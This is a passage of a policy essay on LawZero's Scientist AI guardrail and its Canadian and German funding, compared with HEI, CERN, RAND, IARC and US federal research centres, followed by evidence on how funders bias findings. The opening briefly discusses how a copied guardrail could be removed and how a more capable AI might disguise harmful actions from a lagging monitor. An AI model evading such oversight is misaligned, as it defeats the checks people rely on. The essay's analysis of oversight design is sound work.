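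This works well for systems that LawZero runs itself, but it wouldn't stop a thief who copied the Predictor from removing the guardrail. LawZero is also working on agentic versions of Scientist AI. Its overview *The Scientist AI* describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and says that Scientist AI will be safe because LawZero limits the last two. LawZero would have to loosen both limits to build an agentic version, which the 2026 safety case doesn't cover.

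The guardrail may also lag behind the models it guards. According to Weights & Biases, LawZero wants its guardrails to be at least as capable as those models, and planned to build its early work on open models. Open models trailed closed ones by several months in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, so a guardrail built on an open model could start out behind closed models by a similar margin.

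Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his approach only requires changing the training objective and how the data is processed. If so, LawZero can copy much of what AI companies have already learned. Bengio and colleagues say that, with the same data and computing power, Scientist AI should in principle keep all the predictive ability of an ordinary language model, though they haven't tested this.

LawZero won't have as much computing power as a leading AI company. If it spent C$300 million on chips and nothing on staff, it could buy around 2,300, a small fraction of a leading company's cluster. This assumes the Centre for Future Generations' price per chip and an exchange rate of about C$1.60 to the euro. The guardrail would also take a lot of computing to run, since it needs at least two estimates for each action it checks and many more when it uses the Explainer.

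Judging an action is often easier than thinking of it, which is the best reason to hope that a lagging guardrail can work. A guardrail can detect that a program is deleting a hospital's records even if it couldn't write a virus itself. I expect a lagging guardrail to do well against clumsy or obvious harm but badly against a much more capable AI that is trying to disguise what it is doing. Bengio worries most about the second case.

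Finally, no one has to use Scientist AI. LawZero argues that it will be worth having anyway, because its honesty makes it accurate as well as safe. LawZero hopes researchers will use it to generate and test hypotheses in medicine, climate science and cybersecurity. Usefulness in research might make Scientist AI popular in laboratories, but it wouldn't persuade a company to let the system interrupt a profitable AI agent.

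Running the guardrail also poses a practical problem. If the company runs it on its own computers, it can loosen the threshold whenever customers complain. If LawZero runs it, the company must send LawZero a record of everything its agents do, including work on its customers' private data, and few companies will volunteer for that. Once tests show that a guardrail of this kind works, Canada and Germany could require one in the AI that their own departments buy. That could give LawZero its first large customer, which would help its chances more than another grant. Ottawa also has some influence over Cohere, a Toronto AI company that it has committed about C$240 million to support.

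### How it compares with the 2023 plan

LawZero follows some of Bengio's 2023 rules but not others.

| Rule in the 2023 plan | LawZero in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Non-profit | Yes |
| Governments pay most of the cost | Probably, if Canada and Germany pay the full amount |
| Several democracies agree the terms | Two countries |
| Several laboratories balance one another | One laboratory, with a second office planned |
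| A single mission of defence against rogue AI | Guardrails, scientific research and work on safer agents |
| No pursuit of military or economic dominance | Ministers stress national capability |
| Advances in capability stay secret | Papers describing the method are public |

Having two government funders protects LawZero less than it seems to. Depending on the terms, both governments might have to agree to change its purpose, but either one could probably damage it by ending its payments. The Berlin office won't provide the balance that Bengio wanted from a network, because it will have the same managers and design as the Montreal office. Any serious flaw in Scientist AI would therefore affect the work of both offices.

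The ministers also describe the project differently from how Bengio described his network. In September, Solomon said the investment would help ensure that Canada builds the next generation of AI "on Canadian terms". In February, he and Wildberger had signed a declaration that, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), reflects a shared commitment to "secure, resilient and sovereign AI capabilities".

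Sovereignty in this sense mostly means not depending on foreign suppliers, which is far from dominance. It could even help LawZero, because computers in Canada would give it some protection from the kind of American decision that cut off Britain's institute in September. But a government that pays for national capability may expect its own companies to benefit first, while LawZero's stated aim is to protect everyone. LawZero and its funders might disagree, for example, about whether to let a Chinese developer use the guardrail.

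LawZero has said that its non-profit structure insulates it from "market and government pressures". Its current home page claims insulation only from market pressures and thanks its "government partners". The change may be only stylistic, but the narrower claim is easier to defend now that LawZero has government partners.

LawZero is much more open than the 2023 plan would have allowed. Anyone can read the full safety case, including its proofs and a frank account of what it leaves out, which makes the project much easier to criticise. It also shows competitors a method that, if Bengio is right, will produce very capable AI. That seems a reasonable trade-off while Scientist AI is still mostly a design. Deciding whether to release the weights of a trained Predictor will be harder, because Bengio himself has argued against releasing powerful models.

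## What do older public research bodies show?

LawZero has not yet published a finding that would lose one of its funders money or votes, so nobody knows how it would behave under that kind of pressure. Some older research bodies have faced such pressure. The five in this table study air pollution, particle physics, government technology, defence strategy and cancer.

| Body | Legal form | Who pays | Who chooses the leaders | A test of its independence |
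|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | US non-profit, 1980 | The US environmental regulator and vehicle makers | A board that both funders accept | Re-analysis of the Six Cities study, 1997–2000 |
| CERN | Treaty body, 1954 | Member states, by national income | A council of member states | Break with Russia, 2022–24 |
| Federally funded research and development centres | Run by outside organisations under agreement | Mainly one US agency each | The outside organisation | A study of the F-22 fighter, 2006 |
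| RAND | US non-profit, 1948 | At first, mostly the US Air Force | Its own trustees | Research on the Vietnam War, 1960s |
| International Agency for Research on Cancer | Part of the World Health Organization, 1965 | Participating states, plus grants | A council of those states | Finding on glyphosate, 2015 |

### Two funders who distrust each other

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), in Boston, grew out of a dispute between the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry. In 1977 the Clean Air Act required manufacturers to test how their vehicles' emissions affected health. HEI's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* calls the research of that time "dueling, defensive science" and says it did not advance understanding. The head of the EPA and the car companies' chief executives wanted results that both sides could trust, and HEI opened in 1980.

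The EPA and the makers of vehicles and engines were each to supply half of the core funding of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which pays for the organisation as a whole rather than for one project. Greenbaum (2012), then HEI's president, explained the rest of the design to Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*. The EPA's head and the industry must both accept the board's members, and nobody who currently works for a sponsor may serve. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A second committee, which had no part in the studies, reviews the results and writes a commentary. HEI publishes all its results, including those that find no effect, and takes no position on policy.

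The design lets each funder restrain the other. The manufacturers would refuse a board filled with people who want strict rules, and the EPA would refuse one filled with the manufacturers' friends. The design gives less protection against interests the funders share, such as avoiding an awkward question.

GAO, Congress's auditor, judged in *Air Quality Standards* (1986) that HEI was doing high-quality research, and found that officials at the EPA and in the industry thought it objective. By then HEI had finished only four projects, none of them nearly as controversial as the Six Cities study.

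### Checking the Six Cities study

In 1993, Harvard researchers reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. The death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. The difference was associated with fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. A 1995 study of 552,138 adults in 154 cities, using data from the American Cancer Society, found a difference of 17%.

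The EPA relied partly on these two studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress wanted to see the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Critics also suspected that the researchers hadn't fully allowed for smoking or inactive lifestyles. In April 1997 Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent re-analysis and offered it the data. The American Cancer Society later did the same.

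The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how HEI chose people to oversee and carry out the reanalysis. The board appointed nine experts to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had worked on either study but allowed critics of the studies, and two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about this kind of research. Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis. The experts checked whether the best teams had advocated for or against the new limits, had close ties to the original researchers, or had helped write the EPA's review of the science. They chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

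Everyone involved then signed an agreement on the data. Krewski's team could use all the data, on secure computers, and had to return or destroy its copies afterwards. The original researchers kept ownership, answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but took no part in the analysis. HEI had promised from the start to make all the methods and results public, whatever the results were.

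The team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. It found a few coding errors that made no material difference. It calculated a relative risk of 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with the original 1.26 (a death rate 26% higher), and 1.18 for the larger study, compared with the original 1.17.

The team then tried many other calculations, because repeating the original one couldn't show whether it was the right one to use. It added data that the original researchers had collected but not used, such as marital status and lung function, and data about each city, such as income and the number of hospital beds. Most of these changes made little difference. But the link with fine particles weakened when the team allowed for the tendency of neighbouring cities to have similar air and similar death rates, and also when it included sulphur dioxide, another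 pollutant. The link seemed to be stronger among people who had not finished high school.

The main finding therefore held up, but with more doubt about the size of the effect and which pollutants were responsible. HEI's reviewers also said that no single study of this kind can prove cause and effect. Neither funder got everything it might have wanted, which is some evidence that HEI was independent. A result that overturned the EPA's case would have been stronger evidence, because the EPA provided half the funding.

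### What the funders did next

The re-analysis did not end the dispute. Enstrom (2018), a long-standing critic, told the EPA that his own re-analysis of the cancer society's data had found no robust link between fine particles and deaths. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes how Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, revived the charge that the agency relied on "secret science". It also describes a 2017 study in which a new group of researchers analysed Medicare records and found support for the original conclusion, even at pollution levels below the legal limit.

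The science has largely held up in court. *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026) reports that the EPA cut the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024, and that a federal appeals court upheld the lower limit in June 2026. But *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported in January that the agency would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets such limits. A regulator can therefore leave deaths out of its economic analysis even when an independent laboratory has shown that a pollutant causes them.

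The EPA has also been paying less of HEI's core costs, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2024* and *HEI Annual Report 2025*.

| Year to June | EPA core grants | EPA contracts for energy research | Industry contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $6.0 million | $3.5 million | $5.3 million |
| 2024 | $4.3 million | $2.4 million | $5.3 million |
| 2025 | $2.2 million | $5.1 million | $5.3 million |

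In 2023 the EPA's core grants slightly exceeded the industry's contributions. Two years later they were less than half as large, and more of the EPA's money was tied to a single subject. HEI spent about $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025. Some of the fall in EPA grants may be due to timing, and HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards, lists an EPA grant for HEI's 2025 to 2030 research plan. But a laboratory that relies on two funders to balance each other is vulnerable if one loses interest, and HEI can't compel either to pay.

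### CERN's treaty

CERN's rules make it harder for members to stop paying. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) sets each country's share of the cost by its average national income over three years, and the members revise the shares every three years. A country that wants to leave a programme must give notice and keep paying until at least the end of the following financial year. A country that falls too far behind with its payments normally loses its vote.

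Every country has one vote, however much it pays. Suppose three members have national incomes of €6 trillion, €3 trillion and €1 trillion. They would pay 60%, 30% and 10% of the budget, but the two smaller members could outvote the largest because adopting the budget takes only a two-thirds majority. The members can agree to cap a large country's share, which makes the arrangement easier for that country to accept.

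Under the same formula, Germany, whose economy is about twice the size of Canada's, would pay roughly C$200 million of LawZero's C$300 million. The voting rule would do little for LawZero, though, because with only two members, any majority needs both, and each could block every decision. The rule starts to protect a laboratory from its largest funder only when there are at least three members.

A council of the member states appoints CERN's director-general, also by a two-thirds majority. The director and staff may not take instructions from any government, and the governments promise not to influence them. CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Every member must agree in writing to change any of these rules, so a single country could block an attempt to lift the ban on military work. Bengio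 wants to ban military aims for his network but hasn't said how to enforce the ban. CERN's rules offer a partial answer.

*Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) points to a commitment similar to CERN's at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, and to the "civil clauses" by which German institutions limit themselves to peaceful research.

CERN's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows the limits of its independence. Russia was never a member, but hundreds of scientists from Russian institutes worked on CERN's experiments. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in 2022 and let the cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024, but kept its agreement with the institute in Dubna. Some physicists thought these measures went too far, while Ukraine's supporters wanted stronger ones. The decision belonged to the member governments.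 CERN's treaty protects its staff from pressure by one government, but it was not meant to protect them from all the member governments acting together.

The convention also allows a member to withhold any information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security. This matters little in particle physics, but in a shared AI laboratory the withheld information might include what the other members need to know, such as a new way of breaking into computers.

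### Access in return for not competing

The United States lets outsiders see secret information without making them civil servants through its federally funded research and development centres. Each centre does long-term work for the government agency that sponsors it, but a university, company or non-profit runs it. MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2025), a guide by an organisation that runs several, traces the model to the Second World War, when the government recruited many scientists for military research and still needed them afterwards. There are now 41 centres, and according to Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, the government gave them more than $31 billion for research in the 2024 financial year. They include the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

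These centres can see sensitive government data and companies' trade secrets that ordinary contractors can't. In return, a centre must be free of conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor and generally not compete with companies for other federal work. If the Air Force asks a centre to compare two companies' radars, for example, both companies have to show it their designs. Neither would do so willingly if the centre might use those designs to bid for the next contract.

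An AI evaluator could offer developers the same bargain by promising never to sell an AI model in return for full access to theirs. LawZero would struggle to make that promise because it is training its own AI and hopes others will use it. Developers have a commercial reason to keep out the laboratories Bengio proposes, which would both study other people's AI and build their own.

The rules deal with commercial conflicts much better than with the centres' dependence on their sponsors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes the centres as dependent on federal support. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2025), the sponsor "manages, administers, monitors, funds, and is responsible for" how the government uses the centre. The sponsor also reviews whether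 it still needs the centre before renewing the agreement, which traditionally lasts up to five years. A long agreement lets scientists plan, but a centre with one customer has to consider how criticising that customer might affect the next renewal.

Even the commercial rules depend on people following them. In 2006 a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs three centres, supported buying F-22 fighters under a multiyear contract. The institute's president, the retired admiral Dennis Blair, sat on the board of a company that supplied parts for the F-22. He resigned that year after the connection became public. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded that he had broken the institute's conflict-of-interest rules by not recusing himself, but hadn't influenced the study.

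The inspector may well have been right about the study, but the study's readers had no way to know that at the time. A rule that lets directors judge their own conflicts of interest is weak. An AI laboratory would need a stricter one, because many people qualified to run it own shares in AI companies or used to work for them.

### RAND and the customer's preference

RAND, which runs several of these centres today, began as an Air Force project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. Douglas was also trying to sell aircraft to the Air Force, so the arrangement suited neither Douglas nor its rivals, and in 1948 RAND became a separate non-profit with its own trustees. The Air Force continued to pay for most of its work.

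Some of that work was unwelcome to the Air Force. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues studied where to base American bombers and found that a surprise attack could destroy many of them on the ground at the overseas bases the Air Force planned to use. A large bomber force might therefore invite an attack instead of deterring one. Deterrence depended on how much of the force would survive to strike back, which strategists came to call second-strike capability. Wallsten lists this among several lasting ideas from RAND and its associates, along with the prisoner's dilemma, a simple model of why two rivals may both do worse by acting in their own interests. He thinks these ideas helped make the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty possible, but admits that others might have reached them without RAND.

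Wallsten also acknowledges RAND's failures. He cites Alex Abella's history of RAND, which argues that its researchers' assumption that people would behave rationally and predictably contributed to disastrous mistakes in Vietnam. He also cites Eric Schlosser's research on nuclear accidents, in which engineers learning from near misses did more for safety than strategists' theories did. That is a reason to be wary of any AI institute that studies only incentives and strategy, including the one Wallsten proposes.

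RAND's Vietnam research also shows how a funder can distort the work of an honest laboratory. In the 1960s, RAND staff interviewed prisoners and defectors to learn how committed the Viet Cong were. Leon Gouré concluded that American bombing was wearing down their morale, and his briefings were popular in Washington. His colleague Konrad Kellen concluded from the interviews that the enemy would not give in, but officials heard much more from Gouré.

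This could happen without anyone censoring Kellen. When researchers disagree, a customer can invite back the one whose answer it prefers, even if both worked independently. Publishing all the findings helps because outsiders can then see what the customer ignored. But much of RAND's work on the war was classified or had limited circulation, and Wallsten notes that RAND had great influence in those years with no democratic oversight.

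### A warning about a weedkiller

Companies and politicians put more pressure on the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), in Lyon. IARC belongs to the World Health Organization but has its own governing council, made up mainly of representatives of the states that fund it, and the council chooses its director. In March 2015, IARC gathered 17 experts from 11 countries to review several pesticides. They classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". They based this classification on limited evidence from people, mainly about a cancer called non-Hodgkin lymphoma, stronger evidence from animals, and signs that glyphosate could damage DNA.

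Thousands of Americans with cancer sued Monsanto, and in 2020 Bayer, which had bought the company, agreed to pay around $10 billion to settle most of the claims.

Other authorities disagreed with IARC. In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer in people, and the EPA reached a similar conclusion. IARC's defenders often reply that it judges hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer at all, while regulators judge risk, meaning how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter. Bacon and cigarettes are both in IARC's top hazard category, for example, but a slice of bacon is far less dangerous than a cigarette. This distinction explains only part of the disagreement, because the European authority also assessed hazard. The two bodies weighed the animal studies differently, and the European authority used unpublished industry studies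 that IARC's rules exclude.

Critics had stronger complaints about the process. Reuters reported in 2017 that the chairman of the expert group knew of unpublished data from a large study of American farmers and other pesticide users that showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. He later acknowledged in a lawsuit that the data would have made IARC's finding less likely. IARC did not consider the data because it uses only evidence that is public or about to be. Critics also objected to the role of Christopher Portier, a scientist who advised the group without a vote and soon afterwards became a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto. Republicans in the US House of Representatives questioned American funding for the agency and held a hearing on it in 2018.

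IARC's defenders had good answers to some of these criticisms. If it relied on unpublished studies, outsiders couldn't check its reasoning, and companies could choose which studies to show it. More than 90 scientists signed an article supporting its conclusion over the European one, though Portier was the lead author. Internal Monsanto documents from the lawsuits showed that the company had planned a campaign against the finding before the experts met, and that its staff had helped write scientific papers published under other people's names.

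IARC stood by its classification, which is evidence that it was independent but not that it was right. The farmers' data, published in full in 2018, weaken the case on non-Hodgkin lymphoma. IARC's rule on published evidence made it harder for industry to manipulate, but also slower to take account of new findings. Critics and defenders say little about this trade-off. Any AI laboratory would face it more acutely, because so much of the best evidence about AI models belongs to the companies that make them.

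### What carries over to AI

HEI's data agreement is probably the most useful part to copy. AI companies often have good reasons not to publish evidence. For example, a transcript of a model helping to design a pathogen would itself be dangerous. Under an agreement like HEI's, an outside team could examine the transcripts on a secure computer and repeat the company's analysis, and the company could publish its objections next to the results. This would serve the public better than METR's arrangement for evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that rested on private information.

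HEI's joint funding would be harder to copy. Twenty-eight manufacturers paid the industry's half of the budget in 2000, so the average company supplied less than 2% of the total and HEI could survive if one left in anger. If four frontier developers paid half of an AI laboratory's budget in equal shares, each would supply 12.5%, and losing one would mean cutting programmes or staff.

The distinction between hazard and risk also applies to AI evaluations. A test may show that a model can write a working computer virus, but the harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how well the targets defend themselves. A laboratory that reports only what the model can do will seem alarmist to people who want to know about these other factors. IARC has explained the distinction for years and newspapers still confuse the two, so an AI laboratory should probably publish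 at least a rough estimate of risk beside each finding of hazard.

### A product that changes within months

The Six Cities re-analysis took 39 months from Harvard's request to publication. That delay was acceptable because people were still breathing much the same particles when the results came out. A similar check of GPT-4, requested when Bengio published his proposal in September 2023, would be coming out now, in December 2026, and few people would have much use for the results.

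An AI laboratory with a permanent panel and standing data agreements could skip the 11 months that HEI first spent choosing people and negotiating over data. The analysis, review and publication then took more than two years, which standing agreements would not have shortened much. Slow, careful work is better suited to questions that outlast a single model, such as whether a popular test of biological knowledge predicts how much a model would help a terrorist. If the test proved misleading, the finding would apply to every later model tested in the same way.

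### Who has the best equipment?

CERN owns the most powerful particle collider in the world, so physicists come to it. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) doesn't own much, but it doesn't need to, because any competent university can measure air pollution and car companies have no great advantage in studying death rates. RAND never built nuclear weapons, but its main customer, the US Air Force, controlled the bombers and wanted RAND to see its plans.

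The AI companies under study have the best models and computers and many of the best researchers. A government can pass a law giving a laboratory access to the models, but it can't so easily supply people who understand them as well as their makers do. Of the five precedents, the federal centres come closest to solving this problem, because they combine privileged access with long-term careers outside the companies. They can offer both because their sponsors are powerful customers. The Pentagon can tell an aircraft maker to open its records or lose the contract, whereas the British and Canadian governments are minor customers of the leading AI companies.

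### When the laboratory is the hazard

A serious mistake by HEI or IARC leads to a bad rule or an unnecessary scare. But a laboratory that builds powerful AI could cause the kind of disaster it was set up to prevent, and its independence would leave fewer people able to stop it.

In 2008, some people feared that CERN's new collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. CERN's own physicists assessed the danger, which looks like a conflict of interest. But anyone could check their argument that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth. AI that is more capable than people has no such natural record, so a laboratory's assurance about its own AI would have to rest on much less evidence.

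The nuclear weapons laboratories are a closer comparison. The United States opened a second laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, partly because some scientists thought Los Alamos was too slow in developing the hydrogen bomb. The two have since competed for work and checked each other's designs in secret. This is much like what Bengio wants from his network, except that both weapons laboratories serve the same government. The rivalry gave officials a well-informed second opinion on whether a weapon was safe and would work, and it also gave each laboratory a reason to keep proposing new weapons.

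## How does funding affect findings, and what protects a laboratory?

RAND and the Health Effects Institute are single cases. Medicine has enough cases to measure how funding affects findings, because drug companies pay for thousands of trials and most published trials name their sponsor. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

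Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would. Cochrane rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate quality and for the second as low quality. Only four papers compared results on harms, and their combined estimate was too imprecise for Cochrane to rule out either a large bias in how companies report side effects or no bias at all.

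The company-funded studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so careless work doesn't explain the difference. Cochrane concluded that sponsorship produces a bias that these checks miss. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. A company may sensibly pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, or it may mislead people by testing its drug against a weak rival. An AI laboratory that let a developer choose the comparison could mislead people in the same way, however carefully it ran the test.

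Sharing the cost between funders may help protect findings from a sponsor's influence. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that companies funded alone, and in 80% of those where somebody else also paid. But the difference may also arise because companies prefer to fund their most promising drugs alone.

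### Money in AI research

AI has no equivalent of the Cochrane review. The largest recent study of company funding, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), used acknowledgements to trace the funding of 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences. Companies funded about 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. Of these, 12% became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers that declared none. The study didn't test whether the findings favoured the companies, and its data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

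*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals for links between their authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. In 49% of the papers, an author had a link recent enough to disclose under the journal's rules, but readers could find one in only 20%. The true share is probably higher than 49%, because public records are incomplete. When the researchers compared them with journal editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

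Papers with company links were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work, so the public learns more about the faults of users than those of the platforms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't show that the money caused this imbalance, since companies may have funded people who already studied users.

AI research may be similarly skewed. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that companies focus more on aligning and testing models before release than on problems that appear in use, such as bias. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that companies publish fewer papers on generative AI than universities but dominate the citations in safety research. A publicly funded laboratory that builds on the most cited work could therefore adopt the companies'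 research questions even if it takes no money from them.

### When the government pays

Researchers have studied government funders much less. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted the researchers who ran 208 trials of ways to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce tobacco, alcohol or drug use. Half replied, and 18% of those who answered the relevant questions said their funder had tried to interfere, for instance by delaying publication or asking for different conclusions.

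The rate of reported interference was 28% among respondents funded by ministries, councils and similar bodies, and 19% among those funded by government agencies that exist to support research. No one with only industry or philanthropic funding reported any. With 98 usable answers, these differences could easily be due to chance. The overall rate could be anywhere from 9% to 59%, depending on what happened to the authors who didn't reply. The survey covered only published trials, so it missed any that a funder had kept from being published.

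Other surveys suggest that interference isn't rare. McCrabb and colleagues cite one in which 21% of Australian public health researchers said a government funder had suppressed their work in the previous five and a half years, and another in which 24% of Canadian federal scientists said they had been asked to leave out findings. A research council is probably a safer funder for an AI laboratory than a ministry that promotes AI, because the council has no policy to defend. The figures fit that view but are too weak to prove it.

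### How the pressure works

A funder can influence research without asking anyone to lie. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies fund honest scientists whose interests suit the company, without interfering in their work. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for research on how a lack of exercise contributes to obesity. That research may be sound, but it draws attention away from the role of sugar.

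The same paper shows how the choice of statistical standard can change a conclusion. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 10%. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least that large if there is no real effect, and most scientists require less than 5%. A collaboration with outside academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter method, which corrects for testing many things at once. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The correction raised the p-value from 1.5% to 7.6%, so the researchers didn't count the effect as significant, though they would have under the standard used for well-being. Each standard is defensible by itself, but using the looser one for benefits and the stricter one for harms makes benefits easier to find.

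Funders can also delay or veto a result. McCrabb and colleagues describe an inquiry by Sir Stephen Sedley, a former British judge, which found that the Department of Health deliberately held back research on minimum alcohol prices while Parliament was deciding on the policy. AI models change so quickly that a delay of a few months can have the same effect as a veto.

Researchers may censor themselves before anyone asks. In 2003, Republicans in Congress attacked grants from the US National Institutes of Health, mostly for research on sexual behaviour and drug use. The institutes reviewed the grants, defended them all and cut none. Even so, when Kempner (2008) surveyed 82 of the scientists involved for *The Chilling Effect*, about half had removed words such as "gay" and "AIDS" from later applications, and 24% had reframed or dropped studies. The effect on colleagues who weren't targeted was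 probably smaller, but a laboratory waiting for a grant renewal is in a similar position to the scientists who were.

Protecting the director may not be enough to prevent this. *The trickle-down of political and economic control* (Saikkonen and Väliverronen, 2022) uses ten interviews with environmental researchers to trace how political and economic pressure on state institutes reaches individual scientists through their own organisations.

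Staff may also hope to work for the funder later. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five top research institutions move to industry. An evaluator who plans to apply to OpenAI next year has a reason not to embarrass it, even if OpenAI does not fund the laboratory. This influence is especially hard to detect because the evaluator may not be aware of it.

### A gift that Meta can't take back

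The simplest protection is to take all the money at the start. Meta funded its Oversight Board in a similar way. The Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations. According to the Oversight Board, Meta put $130 million into a trust in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. Meta can't revoke the gifts, and the trust can spend them only on the Board.

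In March 2026 Wallsten cited this trust as an example of structural separation from a funder, but warned that the Board depended on Meta alone. In April, Platformer reported in *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* that Meta had cut the Board's money significantly, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. In May Meta promised enough money to keep the Board running through 2028, but Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that Meta had transferred only half of a reduced sum for 2028.

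The Board had sharply criticised Meta in April 2025 for ending fact-checking in the United States and loosening its rules on speech. Meta may have made the cuts as punishment, but it was also saving money to pay for AI infrastructure, so its motive is unclear.

The Oversight Board's trust prevented Meta from taking back money it had already given, but did not require it to give more. Under a 2024 commitment, Meta was to pay at least $30 million a year for three years. The Board would need a $600 million endowment to provide that much permanently by drawing 5% a year. Meta has given just over $280 million in total, which would support only $14 million a year at that rate, even if the Board had saved all of it.

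Meta also kept some control over the rules. Under Meta's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020), the company chose which trustee would be chair. The Board has since tried to work with AI companies, which might give it other income, but that requires changes to its legal documents that Meta hasn't moved forward with. A donor should therefore give up its say over the rules as well as its claim to the money. Wallsten would ban donors from taking board seats or vetoing decisions.

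Endowments suit small institutes better than laboratories that build AI. If Canada and Germany paid their full C$300 million into an endowment for LawZero, it would provide about C$15 million a year, which wouldn't buy much computing power.

### Five years at a time

Most funders won't pay for an endowment, but some will promise core funding for several years. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, began with £5 million over five years from the Nuffield Foundation, a charity. A grant like this lets researchers follow a surprising result without first asking permission.

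This protection weakens as renewal approaches, as it does for the American federal research centres. A rolling grant is better because the funder decides each year whether to add another year at the end, and if it refuses, the laboratory still has four years to find money elsewhere. Governments find multi-year funding promises hard to keep because legislatures usually approve spending one year at a time.

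### Making developers pay

A compulsory levy would take money from AI companies without letting them choose who receives it or stop paying when they dislike a finding. I know of no such levy for AI research, but Britain has one for gambling. Gambling companies used to pay for much of the research on gambling harm through voluntary donations, and critics worried about their influence. Since April 2025 the law has required licensed operators to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. The Gambling Commission collects the money, and a fifth of it goes to research through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder.

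A similar levy of 0.1% on an AI developer with $20 billion in revenue would raise $20 million a year, more than Wallsten's budget. But the laboratory's income would then rise with sales of the products it evaluates. To avoid this, the government could fix the laboratory's budget first and divide the bill among developers by market share. Companies could still lobby ministers to lower the budget. Most frontier developers are American, so a country such as Canada might only be able to charge them on their Canadian sales.

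### Several states, and a limit on each

Pooling money from several governments protects a laboratory from any one of them only if none provides too large a share. The World Health Organization has more than 190 member states, but after the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave, the organisation cut its planned budget for the next two years by about a fifth.

A laboratory can limit its dependence on any one donor by capping each donor's share of its budget. The United Nations limits any country's share of its regular budget to 22%, and only the United States pays that much. Even so, late American payments have repeatedly left the UN short of cash, so a laboratory might need a lower cap to survive losing its largest donor.

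Capping each donor's share also means refusing some money. Suppose a laboratory limits each donor to 20% of its budget and has raised $8 million from several small donors. If a government then offers $20 million, the laboratory can accept only $2 million, because anything more would exceed 20% of the total. LawZero couldn't rely on just two governments under such a rule, since one of them would have to supply at least half. A cap should also count gifts in kind, such as NVIDIA's computing for LawZero or the model credits promised to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. Otherwise, a company could become the main donor without giving any cash.

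### Boards and contracts

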